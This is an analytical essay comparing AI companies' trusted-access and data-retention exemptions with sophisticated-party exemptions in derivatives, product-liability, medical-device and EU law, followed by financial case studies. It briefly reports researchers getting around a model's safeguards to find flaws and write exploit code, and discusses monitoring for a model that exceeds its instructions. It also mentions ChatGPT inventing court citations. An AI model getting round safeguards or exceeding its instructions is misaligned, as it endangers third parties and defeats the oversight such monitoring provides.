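| Work it opens up | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Security duties added | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
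| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

All three tiers still ban some uses, including mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage. They also don't relax the biology safeguards, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with biological viruses. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the relaxed access until it is back within the limit.

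The programme has widened quickly. In June only a small group of partners had Mythos. Now an independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and hope for an answer in two days. Access to Mythos no longer means one fixed set of permissions, because its safeguards depend on the tier.

By default, an approved organisation may use the programme only on its own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. Under one kind of approval, the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. These limits address the risk that customers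 will gain access through an approved firm without being approved themselves. That problem hardly arose under the 2000 Act, because a bank that qualified as an eligible contract participant could not pass on its status to a customer.

### Biology and chemistry

The life-science programmes are narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons and continues to monitor for abuse.

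In June Anthropic planned a programme that would give a small number of researchers its newest model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. This mirrors what Glasswing members got. A drug company's virologists have no obvious need to write exploits, so there is little reason to give them that ability just because their laboratory has passed a check.

Better classifiers can make some exemptions unnecessary. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. These improvements help cancer researchers who have never heard of a trusted access programme, and nobody has to judge who deserves trust. But they can't help much with dual-use requests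 that defenders and attackers word identically.

### New models during the release pause

Trusted access would matter more if verified users received new models unavailable to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argued in November that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely (Amodei, 2026). The company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also put off training its next frontier model until January, but that the delay does not affect models already available.

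Verified users can therefore keep using Mythos 5.2. It is unclear whether Anthropic will give them anything newer while the pause lasts. A pause on *general* release still allows a restricted one, like the one that gave Glasswing members Mythos Preview about two months before the public got a comparable model. If that happens again, exempt users will have a longer head start in finding flaws and be the first people outside the company to discover how the new model misbehaves.

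### The dispute over data retention

In 2026, large businesses argued about terms on record-keeping. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June applied to all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic that came through other companies' cloud services. The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) summarises the rule's limits on human access. Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers used tools that blocked copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they viewed a conversation.

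Many regulated firms still could not accept the data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The article overstates the conflict, since the regulation allows a supplier to store personal data under certain conditions, but those conditions can be onerous. A firm that lets a new supplier hold client data may have to notify every client and amend its contracts. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and a reviewer at an AI company may not qualify even if the company logs the access carefully.

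In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps prompts and outputs on the customer's infrastructure. A planned option would store them on OpenAI's infrastructure instead, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related interactions. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem, and may act on that information, but can't see the content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the evidence if it wants to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule.

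On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep their Claude logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or a stolen login. Flags go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now needs someone to review those alerts.

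The two designs therefore differ in who can act on a warning. OpenAI can restrict an account in response to a signal without being able to read what triggered it, which protects outsiders from a dishonest customer but may punish an honest one by mistake. In Anthropic's design, the customer decides first, and it knows much better than Anthropic whether its staff were authorised to attack a given system. This works less well when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic mentions no duty for customers to report what their reviews find, although individual contracts may contain one.

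PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that eligible customers had zero retention on Fable in the interim, while the June rule stayed in force for non-enterprise subscribers. It also notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even without bad faith, those incentives meant that a bank could get the rule changed, while an independent researcher could only accept it or not use the model.

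### The case for keeping less, and the case against

The best privacy argument concerns people who are not Anthropic's customers, such as a law firm's clients or a hospital's patients. They shared information in confidence and may never have heard of the AI company that would hold a copy. A hacker could steal any extra copy, or a court could demand it. Storing the data for thirty days exposes these people to those risks and gives them no particular benefit. The risks remain even if approved reviewers seldom look at the data, as promised, because the copy still exists.

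Relaxing retention requirements could also improve safety. Regulated firms that can't accept retention may instead use a rival's model under weaker monitoring, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run with no outside monitoring. Looser monitoring that these firms accept may therefore catch more misuse than stricter monitoring they avoid. Large banks also already monitor their own staff for misconduct, so at least some of them are well placed to review flagged activity.

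The case against interim zero retention starts from Anthropic's own reason for the June rule, that some attacks are visible only across many prompts. If that is right, customers with zero retention were insufficiently monitored during the interim, even though classifiers still screened each request. Retention also benefits others. When someone finds a new jailbreak at one firm, a supplier that can read the prompts can learn from it and protect every other firm and the public, a benefit that no single customer has much reason to consider. This is harder when the logs are locked in many separate cloud accounts.

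Customer-held logs are a reasonable compromise between these arguments because they still allow patterns to be detected without moving the client's secrets. Zero retention without a substitute is much harder to defend for the most capable models, except as a temporary measure for firms with good monitoring of their own.

### Zero retention together with relaxed cyber safeguards

A security team might want both a permissive model and zero retention. In April OpenAI warned that its permissive models might come with limits on uses it could not see, such as those with zero retention. The current terms place a limit of this kind on GPT-6 Cyber, which a project with zero retention can use only after setting up Private Safety Processing.

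Anthropic normally requires data retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program. But an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos may use every model in the programme with zero retention, as long as the use is internal. For these organisations, Anthropic has loosened the classifiers that would have stopped a dangerous request and has also given up the records that would have shown a pattern of such requests.

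Security teams have an unusually good privacy reason for wanting this. When a bank uses Mythos to search its own systems for weaknesses, the output lists ways to break into the bank. If Anthropic stored thirty days of these lists from many banks, its storage would be a very attractive target for attackers. The programme's login rules and limits on user numbers make it harder for an outsider to take over an account.

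However, the programme counts independent bug bounty research as internal use. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its products, so the researcher may be working on someone else's systems. The owner has agreed to testing under certain rules, but if the researcher's model goes beyond them, Anthropic may have no record of what it did.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which businesses can use Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated flags, which the programme requires by default. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that have a retention exemption, which has the odd effect of limiting relaxed cyber safeguards on that service to organisations it has excused from keeping records.

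### Whom each safeguard protects

The argument from consent, which justified much of the 2000 Act, is that people may waive protections that exist for their own benefit. Applying it to AI requires deciding whom each safeguard protects. The sorting below is a judgement, and several safeguards could go in more than one row.

| Mainly protects | Safeguard | What happens to it for exempt customers |
|---|---|---|
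| The user | Stricter behaviour for users under 18 | OpenAI admits only adults to its individual programme |
| The user | Checks before the model takes a destructive action on the user's systems | OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to use more of them |
| The user and the user's clients | Resistance to prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document | Outside the exemptions |
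| The user's clients | Limits on who can store and read prompts | Stronger under zero retention and customer-held logs |
| Strangers | Classifiers and trained refusals for cyberattacks | Looser, by tier |
| Strangers | Classifiers for biology and chemistry | Looser in separate programmes |
| Strangers | Bans on extortion, mass destruction of data and similar acts | Kept |
| Strangers, and the user if someone steals the login | Detection of misuse across many prompts | Kept for most experts, shared with the customer under customer-held logs, lost under plain zero retention |
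| Strangers and the user | Login and device security | Stricter |
| Strangers and the user | Monitoring for a model that exceeds its instructions | OpenAI applies it to all external tool use by GPT-6 Astra |

A user's competence is a reason to lift only the safeguards that protect that user. An experienced engineer who wants to skip a warning about deleting her own files can reasonably say that the risk is hers. Yet the companies lift almost no safeguards of this kind. Their expert tiers instead loosen the cyber and biology safeguards, which protect other people. A user's competence doesn't make those people safer, and if anything it makes a malicious user more dangerous to them.

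Skill matters when the user means well, because a good tester is less likely to crash a hospital's network by accident, but it can't be the main justification for access. The better justification is public benefit. Strangers are safer overall if defenders have these tools, because defenders will find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise use. OpenAI lists an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem among the things it considers. To rely on public benefit, a company needs evidence that the user is honest, is authorised to do the work and can keep the account secure. Expertise and wealth don't establish any of these.

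The retention exemptions aren't based on competence either. A bank asks for zero retention on the grounds that it owes its clients confidentiality, which generally only they can waive. The exemption therefore protects the clients at some risk to another group of outsiders, the possible victims of misuse. The President's Working Group faced no tradeoff quite like this in 1999.

### How the terms compare with the 2000 Act

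The expert tiers look more like the CFTC's conditional exemption of 1993 than like the Act that replaced it, because they loosen refusals but keep the most important bans and attach conditions. They also usually increase monitoring of the people they exempt, which makes them stricter than either in that respect. Congress left regulators no general way to monitor the parties it exempted for financial swaps.

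The AI exemptions are also narrower. Under the 2000 Act, a firm with enough assets could trade interest-rate, currency and credit swaps without showing that it understood any of them. A security firm approved by Anthropic is not exempted from its biology restrictions, and OpenAI can decide for each new model what an existing approval allows. OpenAI therefore has to reconsider the exemption every few months, while Congress left most of its exemptions in place for nearly ten years.

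The retention exemptions are closer to the 2000 Act. A supplier that agrees to zero retention can punish misconduct but is badly placed to discover it, which is roughly the position Congress put the SEC in. Customer-held logs are better, since the records exist and the supplier's software reads them. They resemble the records that the Act required electronic energy markets to keep, except that the CFTC could demand to see those.

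Combining zero retention with relaxed cyber safeguards comes closest to a blanket exemption, though it still has bans and admission checks that Congress did not impose on swap traders. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access to the cyber programme at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, but under zero retention it has given up much of its ability to see such activity.

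## Exemptions for professional users in AI law

The 2000 Act exempted a sophisticated party's own trades, whereas exemptions for professional users of AI mostly excuse the company that makes the tool. What the company owes to a third person, such as a patient, then depends on the user's competence. The table sets out a bill, two exclusions already in law and an emergency order.

| Rule | Whose use counts | What falls away | What remains | Who bears the loss |
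|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US bill, not passed) | Licensed professionals serving clients | Most lawsuits against the developer over the AI's errors | Published documentation, and liability for recklessness and fraud | The professional if negligent, otherwise the injured person |
| Clinical software exclusion (US) | Health professionals | Regulation as a medical device | The professional must be able to review the basis for the advice | Whoever ordinary liability law picks, and the patient if it picks nobody |
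| Research exclusion (EU AI Act) | Anyone, if the system exists only for scientific research | The whole AI Act | Other laws, such as data protection | Whoever ordinary liability law picks |
| Access order of June 2026 (US, since lifted) | Organisations on a government list | The need for an export licence | The company's promises to the government | Customers left off the list, who lost access |

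### Warning the expert instead of the public

Similar but older rules exist in the law on dangerous products. A manufacturer that knows of a danger in its product normally has to warn the people who use it. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states follow, the maker of a prescription drug can meet this duty by warning the doctor. A patient who suffers a side effect then can't sue the maker merely because nobody warned her directly. The reason is that she needs a prescription to get the drug, and her doctor knows about her other illnesses and medicines, while the manufacturer doesn't.

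The sophisticated user doctrine removes the duty to warn people of dangers they should know about from their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued a manufacturer for not warning him about phosgene, a poisonous gas that some refrigerants give off when heated. He said the gas had made him ill. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because trained technicians could be expected to know of the hazard, whether or not he personally did. The court used membership of a trained group as a proxy for knowledge, much as derivatives law uses a firm's assets as a proxy for its understanding of swaps.

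The argument from consent fits the technician's case fairly well, since he was both the expert and the person who got hurt, but it fits the patient's case less well because she depends on someone else's expertise.

Both doctrines assume that the expert can recognise the danger. That is reasonable for phosgene, which forms under known conditions that a technician can learn once and then avoid. A language model, however, may summarise 99 patient files correctly and invent a test result in the hundredth. Doctors have heard that these models make mistakes, but that doesn't help them find the bad file. They have to check every summary, which may take as long as doing the work without the model.

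The doctrines are also narrow, since they remove only the duty to warn. A drug company is still liable if it sells a contaminated batch, however expert the doctor is, or if it hides a side effect from doctors.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a much broader protection for AI developers. US Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or the RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Learned professionals are people with a licence or similar authorisation who owe their clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement when they use tools.

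In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including any hidden prompt it receives before the user's request. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals clearly about known failures.

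*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, argues for the bill on the grounds that developers face different liability rules in each state, even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that this discourages investment. Professionals would still have to verify what the AI produces and stand behind their advice. The bargain is attractive because a lawyer can see the facts of a case and the developer can't, and because few companies would otherwise publish their hidden prompts in full.

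However, the immunity is very wide. The bill's definition of an error includes false or incomplete output of a kind "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Failing to guard against foreseeable harm is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence, so a careless developer would keep its immunity if it had published the documents and disclosed the faults it knew about. It would lose the immunity only for recklessness or wilful misconduct, and clients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

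Suppose a doctor asks an AI system for a dose and the answer is ten times too high. A competent doctor would notice, so a doctor who prescribes it anyway is negligent and the patient can recover damages. But if the answer is wrong in a way that a careful doctor would miss, the doctor has met the standard of care, the developer is immune, and the patient probably gets nothing. The patient is therefore least likely to recover damages when the error is hardest to detect, which is also when the premise behind the exemption fails.

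The immunity also covers claims by people who never hired the professional. If an engineer uses AI to design a footbridge and the bridge falls on a passer-by, the developer could invoke the Act against the passer-by's claim.

The requirement of independent judgement might soften this. A doctor who approves every output unread is arguably not acting as a learned professional, and the developer might then lose its protection. But courts could instead read the requirement as describing the profession in general, not the individual doctor's conduct. If they did look at individual conduct, a developer's immunity would depend on the habits of doctors it can't observe, which would undercut the certainty the bill is supposed to provide.

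According to VentureBeat (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that had advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill but had three reservations. A company could keep its specification secret if it accepted liability, it could redact too much, and it would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault, which might be too long in a crisis. The bill is more lenient about deadlines than this suggests, because a late developer loses its immunity only if the delay itself causes a later harm. Allowing companies to choose secrecy matters less to injured clients, who could still sue, than to people who want to know how the most capable models work.

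In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced, eight months after it was meant to take effect. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that the tracker also lists, would create a federal right to sue developers and deployers for harm that their systems cause.

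### Software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
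- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

As with the CFTC's 1993 exemption, a qualified user is necessary but not sufficient. "Health professional" covers doctors, nurses, pharmacists and many others. Software that gives the same advice to patients or their carers still counts as a device.

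A developer that meets the criteria avoids device regulation, including clearance or approval before sale. Unlike the RISE Act, the exclusion does not give anyone immunity. An injured patient can still sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer, but loses the protection of an official check before the software reaches the clinic.

The criteria don't closely match experts' ability to detect faults. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software and disagree with it, yet software that reads scans stays regulated. Software that produces a risk score from thousands of past patients may be exempt, even though a doctor can't recalculate the score in her head. The FDA had long regulated software that reads images, which probably explains the difference better than how easily a doctor can check the output.

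The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by explaining in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, which patients the data came from and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. The agency considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may escape regulation, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours may not. National Law Review warns developers that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings.

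In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options. It had previously treated such software as a device, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* notes that the new guidance loosened positions the agency had defended a year earlier, when it rejected a petition.

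FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that single-answer software still fails the legal test, and that the FDA has only promised not to act. The CFTC did much the same for swaps in 1989. Such a promise gives developers less certainty than a statute would, but the FDA can withdraw it if patients are harmed.

### Whether clinicians check the advice

The legal test is whether software enables review by clinicians. A developer doesn't have to show that clinicians actually do the review, or that they catch errors when they do.

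Experiments give some reason to doubt that explanations help professionals reject bad AI advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written case descriptions. Without help, their answers were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a sound AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some predictions also came with pictures showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, which is roughly the kind of explanation that is supposed to make review possible. With these pictures, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

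Expertise helps protect users against AI errors, though perhaps not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists put 82.3% of the mammograms in the correct category when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

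These studies don't test the exclusion directly. Both involved images, so such software would still count as a device, and people may behave differently with real patients. Clinicians can also dismiss software's advice too readily. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were trivial, but a clinician who dismisses nearly everything isn't reviewing the advice either.

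Professionals sometimes skip even easy checks. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, though looking them up would have taken minutes. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Hospitals may also discourage clinicians from disagreeing with AI software. Steptoe's tracker lists a bill, the Right to Override Act, that would protect clinicians who overrule an AI system.

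A tool that is right often enough may help patients even if nobody checks it, and a defender of the exclusion can offer this as a good reason to allow the tool. But this argument depends on the tool's accuracy, which an FDA review could test before sale, and very little on the clinician's expertise.

### The EU exclusion for scientific research

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate provision excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not tests in real-world conditions. Neither exclusion requires a degree, a licence or a minimum amount of money, because both depend on the system's purpose and how people use it.

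The Act doesn't apply to a model that a hospital's researchers build to classify tumours for one study, but it does apply once the hospital starts treating patients with the model. The exclusion doesn't cover Anthropic when a biologist uses Claude in the laboratory, because Anthropic developed Claude for general use. A supplier therefore can't avoid its duties by finding expert customers, although it could under the RISE Act.

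The exclusion makes sense for a law that mostly regulates products. Universities would struggle with paperwork designed for commercial suppliers, and researchers are still subject to data protection law and the ethical standards of their field. But a model's research purpose is little indication of how dangerous it is. A model that designs proteins could help someone design a toxin even if its makers never sell the model. Ethics committees and biosafety rules deal mainly with experiments and may not cover what happens if somebody steals the model. If the researchers publish the model for anyone to download, it is doubtful that research is still its sole purpose, and it is unclear where the exclusion ends.

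### The US access order of June 2026

For a little over two weeks in June 2026, the US government, rather than Anthropic, decided who could use the company's newest models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to block access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would have to switch off both models for every customer.

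The order was a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this surprised lawyers. In three published opinions, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

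The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the technique gave attackers almost no new capability.

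In the government's defence, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic itself thought the model was too dangerous for the public without safeguards. If people could easily remove the safeguards, officials would have had good reason to step in. But the evidence Anthropic described doesn't show that the safeguards were easy to remove, and the order gave no details of the government's concern.

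On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex named more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model, so nationality no longer restricted access for people who worked at these organisations.

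Mythos became available again before Fable, even though it was the less restricted model. Officials were willing to rely on the identity of Mythos users before they were willing to rely on Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's list of partners had included foreign organisations, and Semafor reports that the government thought some were too closely linked to China. The government's list was therefore narrower than Anthropic's, for a reason unrelated to the users' skill.

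Officials can draw up a list of names quickly, and they may know things about an organisation that no general definition would capture. But a business left off the list can't easily work out how to qualify, whereas under the 2000 Act a firm could compare the definition with its own accounts. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a judge to vacate the order.

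The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement inconvenienced members of the public too.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and had told the government who they were. The companies have since largely regained the power to choose trusted users, but with conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments.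 The commitment to report malicious activity is in some tension with the retention exemptions that Anthropic granted later in the year.

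## How each system decides who is sophisticated

In 2001, a firm that wanted to trade swaps could have its accountant apply most of the 2000 Act's definition in an afternoon, but an applicant to an AI company's security programme has to satisfy the company, which is also the seller.

### The eligible contract participant test

Congress based its definition of an eligible contract participant largely on the CFTC's 1993 list of eligible swap participants, but added individuals with more than $5 million who were trading to manage a risk. The table gives the main categories as Congress enacted them, with the 2010 changes that now appear in Title 7 of the U.S. Code.

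| Party | Test in 2000 | Change in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, regulated insurer, regulated investment fund or brokerage firm | Legal type, whatever the size | None |
| Company or other organisation | Total assets above $10 million, or net worth above $1 million if the contract relates to its business, or a guarantee from certain qualifying parties | None |
| Employee benefit plan | Total assets above $5 million, or a regulated adviser, bank or insurer making its investment decisions | None |
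| Commodity pool (a fund that trades derivatives) | Total assets above $5 million and a regulated operator | For some currency trades, every investor must qualify too |
| State or local public body | $25 million in investments it manages at its own discretion, or a bank, broker or similar firm as counterparty, or a commercial involvement with the commodity | $25 million became $50 million |
| Individual | Total assets above $10 million, or above $5 million if managing a risk | Same sums, but only discretionary investments count |

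The company with the $10 million loan would need a net worth of only $1 million, because it is using the swap to manage the risk of a debt. This is one of the few places in the definition where the reason for trading affects who qualifies. The provision for benefit plans comes closest to a test of knowledge, since a small plan qualifies under it if a regulated professional makes the decisions.

Otherwise the test is based on legal type and size. A firm can pass even if nobody there has dealt with a swap before, or if it has cheated counterparties, while a professor who has taught derivatives pricing for thirty years and saved $2 million fails. The test is also a rough measure of the ability to bear a loss, because total assets don't take debts into account. A property company with $10.1 million of buildings and $10 million of mortgages passes, although a loss of $200,000 would make it insolvent.

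The CFTC could admit such a professor under a catch-all clause, which covers anyone it considers eligible "in light of the financial or other qualifications of the person". The agency can therefore admit people because of their knowledge, but the definition has no clause for excluding a rich firm that lacks it.

The 2010 changes were modest. Individuals could no longer qualify by owning a house or farmland, though a company that owns $11 million of farmland still does. Congress doubled the threshold for public bodies but kept the alternative that depends on the counterparty, so a town with no investments could still qualify if it dealt with a bank. Congress did not change the $10 million threshold for companies, which still applies today although consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000.

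### Orange County

Robert Citron, the treasurer of Orange County, California, ran an investment pool of about $7.5 billion for the county and nearly 200 cities, school districts and other public bodies. That was 300 times the threshold Congress later set for a public body. He borrowed about $13 billion more against the pool's securities and bet that interest rates would stay low, partly by buying notes that paid less interest when market rates rose. When the Federal Reserve raised rates repeatedly in 1994, the pool lost about $1.6 billion, more than a fifth of what its members had put in, and the county filed for bankruptcy that December.

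Citron had been treasurer for more than twenty years, but he told state senators afterwards that he wished he had had more training in complex securities. He was facing a criminal investigation, which gave him reason to play down his expertise. A public warning from John Moorlach, an accountant who ran against him in the spring of 1994, is better evidence that the danger was visible. Moorlach said the strategy would lose heavily if rates went up, but voters re-elected Citron.

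Most of the loss came from borrowing and from notes that were legally securities, so the case offers little evidence of how the 2000 Act would have worked. It is still relevant to the premise of the Act's test, because a dealer could tell from the pool's size that it could pay for expert advice, but not whether Citron would take any.

### Procter & Gamble and Bankers Trust

Procter & Gamble's dispute with Bankers Trust, mentioned earlier for the $157 million charge it led to, is more useful because the court's opinion includes the terms of the contracts. Feikens (1996), in *Procter & Gamble Co. v. Bankers Trust Co*, describes a five-year swap agreed in November 1993 on a notional amount of $200 million. The bank would pay a fixed 5.30%. For the first six months Procter & Gamble would pay a market rate less 0.75 percentage points, a discount worth $1.5 million a year. For the remaining four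 and a half years it would pay the same discounted rate plus a "spread", fixed once on a set date by this formula:

spread = (98.5 × five-year Treasury yield ÷ 5.78% − price of the thirty-year Treasury bond) ÷ 100

The danger is that the first term magnifies changes in the five-year yield. If the spread is already above zero and the yield rises by one percentage point, the spread rises by about 17 percentage points (98.5 divided by 5.78), or $34 million a year on $200 million. Bond prices fall when yields rise, which pushes the spread up further. In an ordinary swap of the same size, a one-point rise in the floating rate would have cost Procter & Gamble $2 million a year. The company had taken on about seventeen times that exposure in exchange for a discount of $1.5 million.

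In February 1994 Procter & Gamble signed a second swap, linked to German interest rates, with a multiplier of ten. Rates rose in both countries. The company got out of both swaps before the dates for setting the spreads. By then, the bank said it was owed more than $200 million.

Procter & Gamble said that Bankers Trust had deceived it, and had tapes of the bank's employees talking. *The Bankers Trust Tapes* (Holland, Himelstein and Schiller, 1995) quotes one employee discussing the profit on a deal with Procter & Gamble: "They would never be able to know how much money was taken". Traders also discussed a "rip-off factor" in dealings with nine corporate customers, according to Usborne's *Bankers Trust accused in $195m 'rip-off' lawsuit*. One side selected these extracts from 6,500 recordings. The economist Merton Miller thought that nobody in the business took traders' trash talk seriously,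 according to American Banker's *P&G Settlement a Huge Victory for Derivatives*.

Judge Feikens nevertheless held that the bank owed Procter & Gamble no fiduciary duty (a duty to put the customer's interests first), because both were sophisticated companies dealing on business terms. The swaps fell under the CFTC's 1993 exemption. The agency's fraud rules still applied, but Procter & Gamble had no right to sue under them. Feikens also remarked that federal guidelines on banks' derivatives business protected banks and their shareholders, and did not directly protect the companies they traded with. That weakens one reason the President's Working Group gave for exclusion, that most dealers already had a federal supervisor.

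The parties settled in 1996, before a jury could decide whether the bank had committed fraud, so it is unclear whether Procter & Gamble misread a formula or was deceived. The company's size did not protect it when it signed, but it helped later, because the company could afford the lawsuit. It reportedly settled for about $35 million, a fraction of what the bank had claimed. A small manufacturer with $11 million in assets would have had the same legal status but much less chance of obtaining 6,500 tapes.

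### The securitisation managers' own houses

Orange County and Procter & Gamble are two famous failures, and it would be easy to find large investors who did well in 1994. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied a larger group and tested knowledge more directly. The group traded and packaged mortgage securities, the market at the centre of the 2008 crisis. One account of that crisis is that these people knew house prices would crash but were paid to carry on. The paper examined their own home purchases, on the reasoning that a manager who expected a crash would at least avoid it there, since no bonus rewarded a bad purchase.

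The study sampled 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in January 2006. It compared them with 400 equity analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law, matched to the managers by age and location. It used public records to trace every home these 1,200 people bought or sold from 2000 to 2010.

The managers didn't sell early. In 2005, near the peak, they sold off 0.024 homes per homeowner, against 0.044 for the analysts and 0.060 for the lawyers. They also bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a higher rate, 0.121 per homeowner that year, against 0.070 for the analysts and 0.082 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the gap in this buying rate was statistically significant for the analysts but not for the lawyers. Over the whole period, the managers'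 housing portfolios did significantly worse than those of both other groups.

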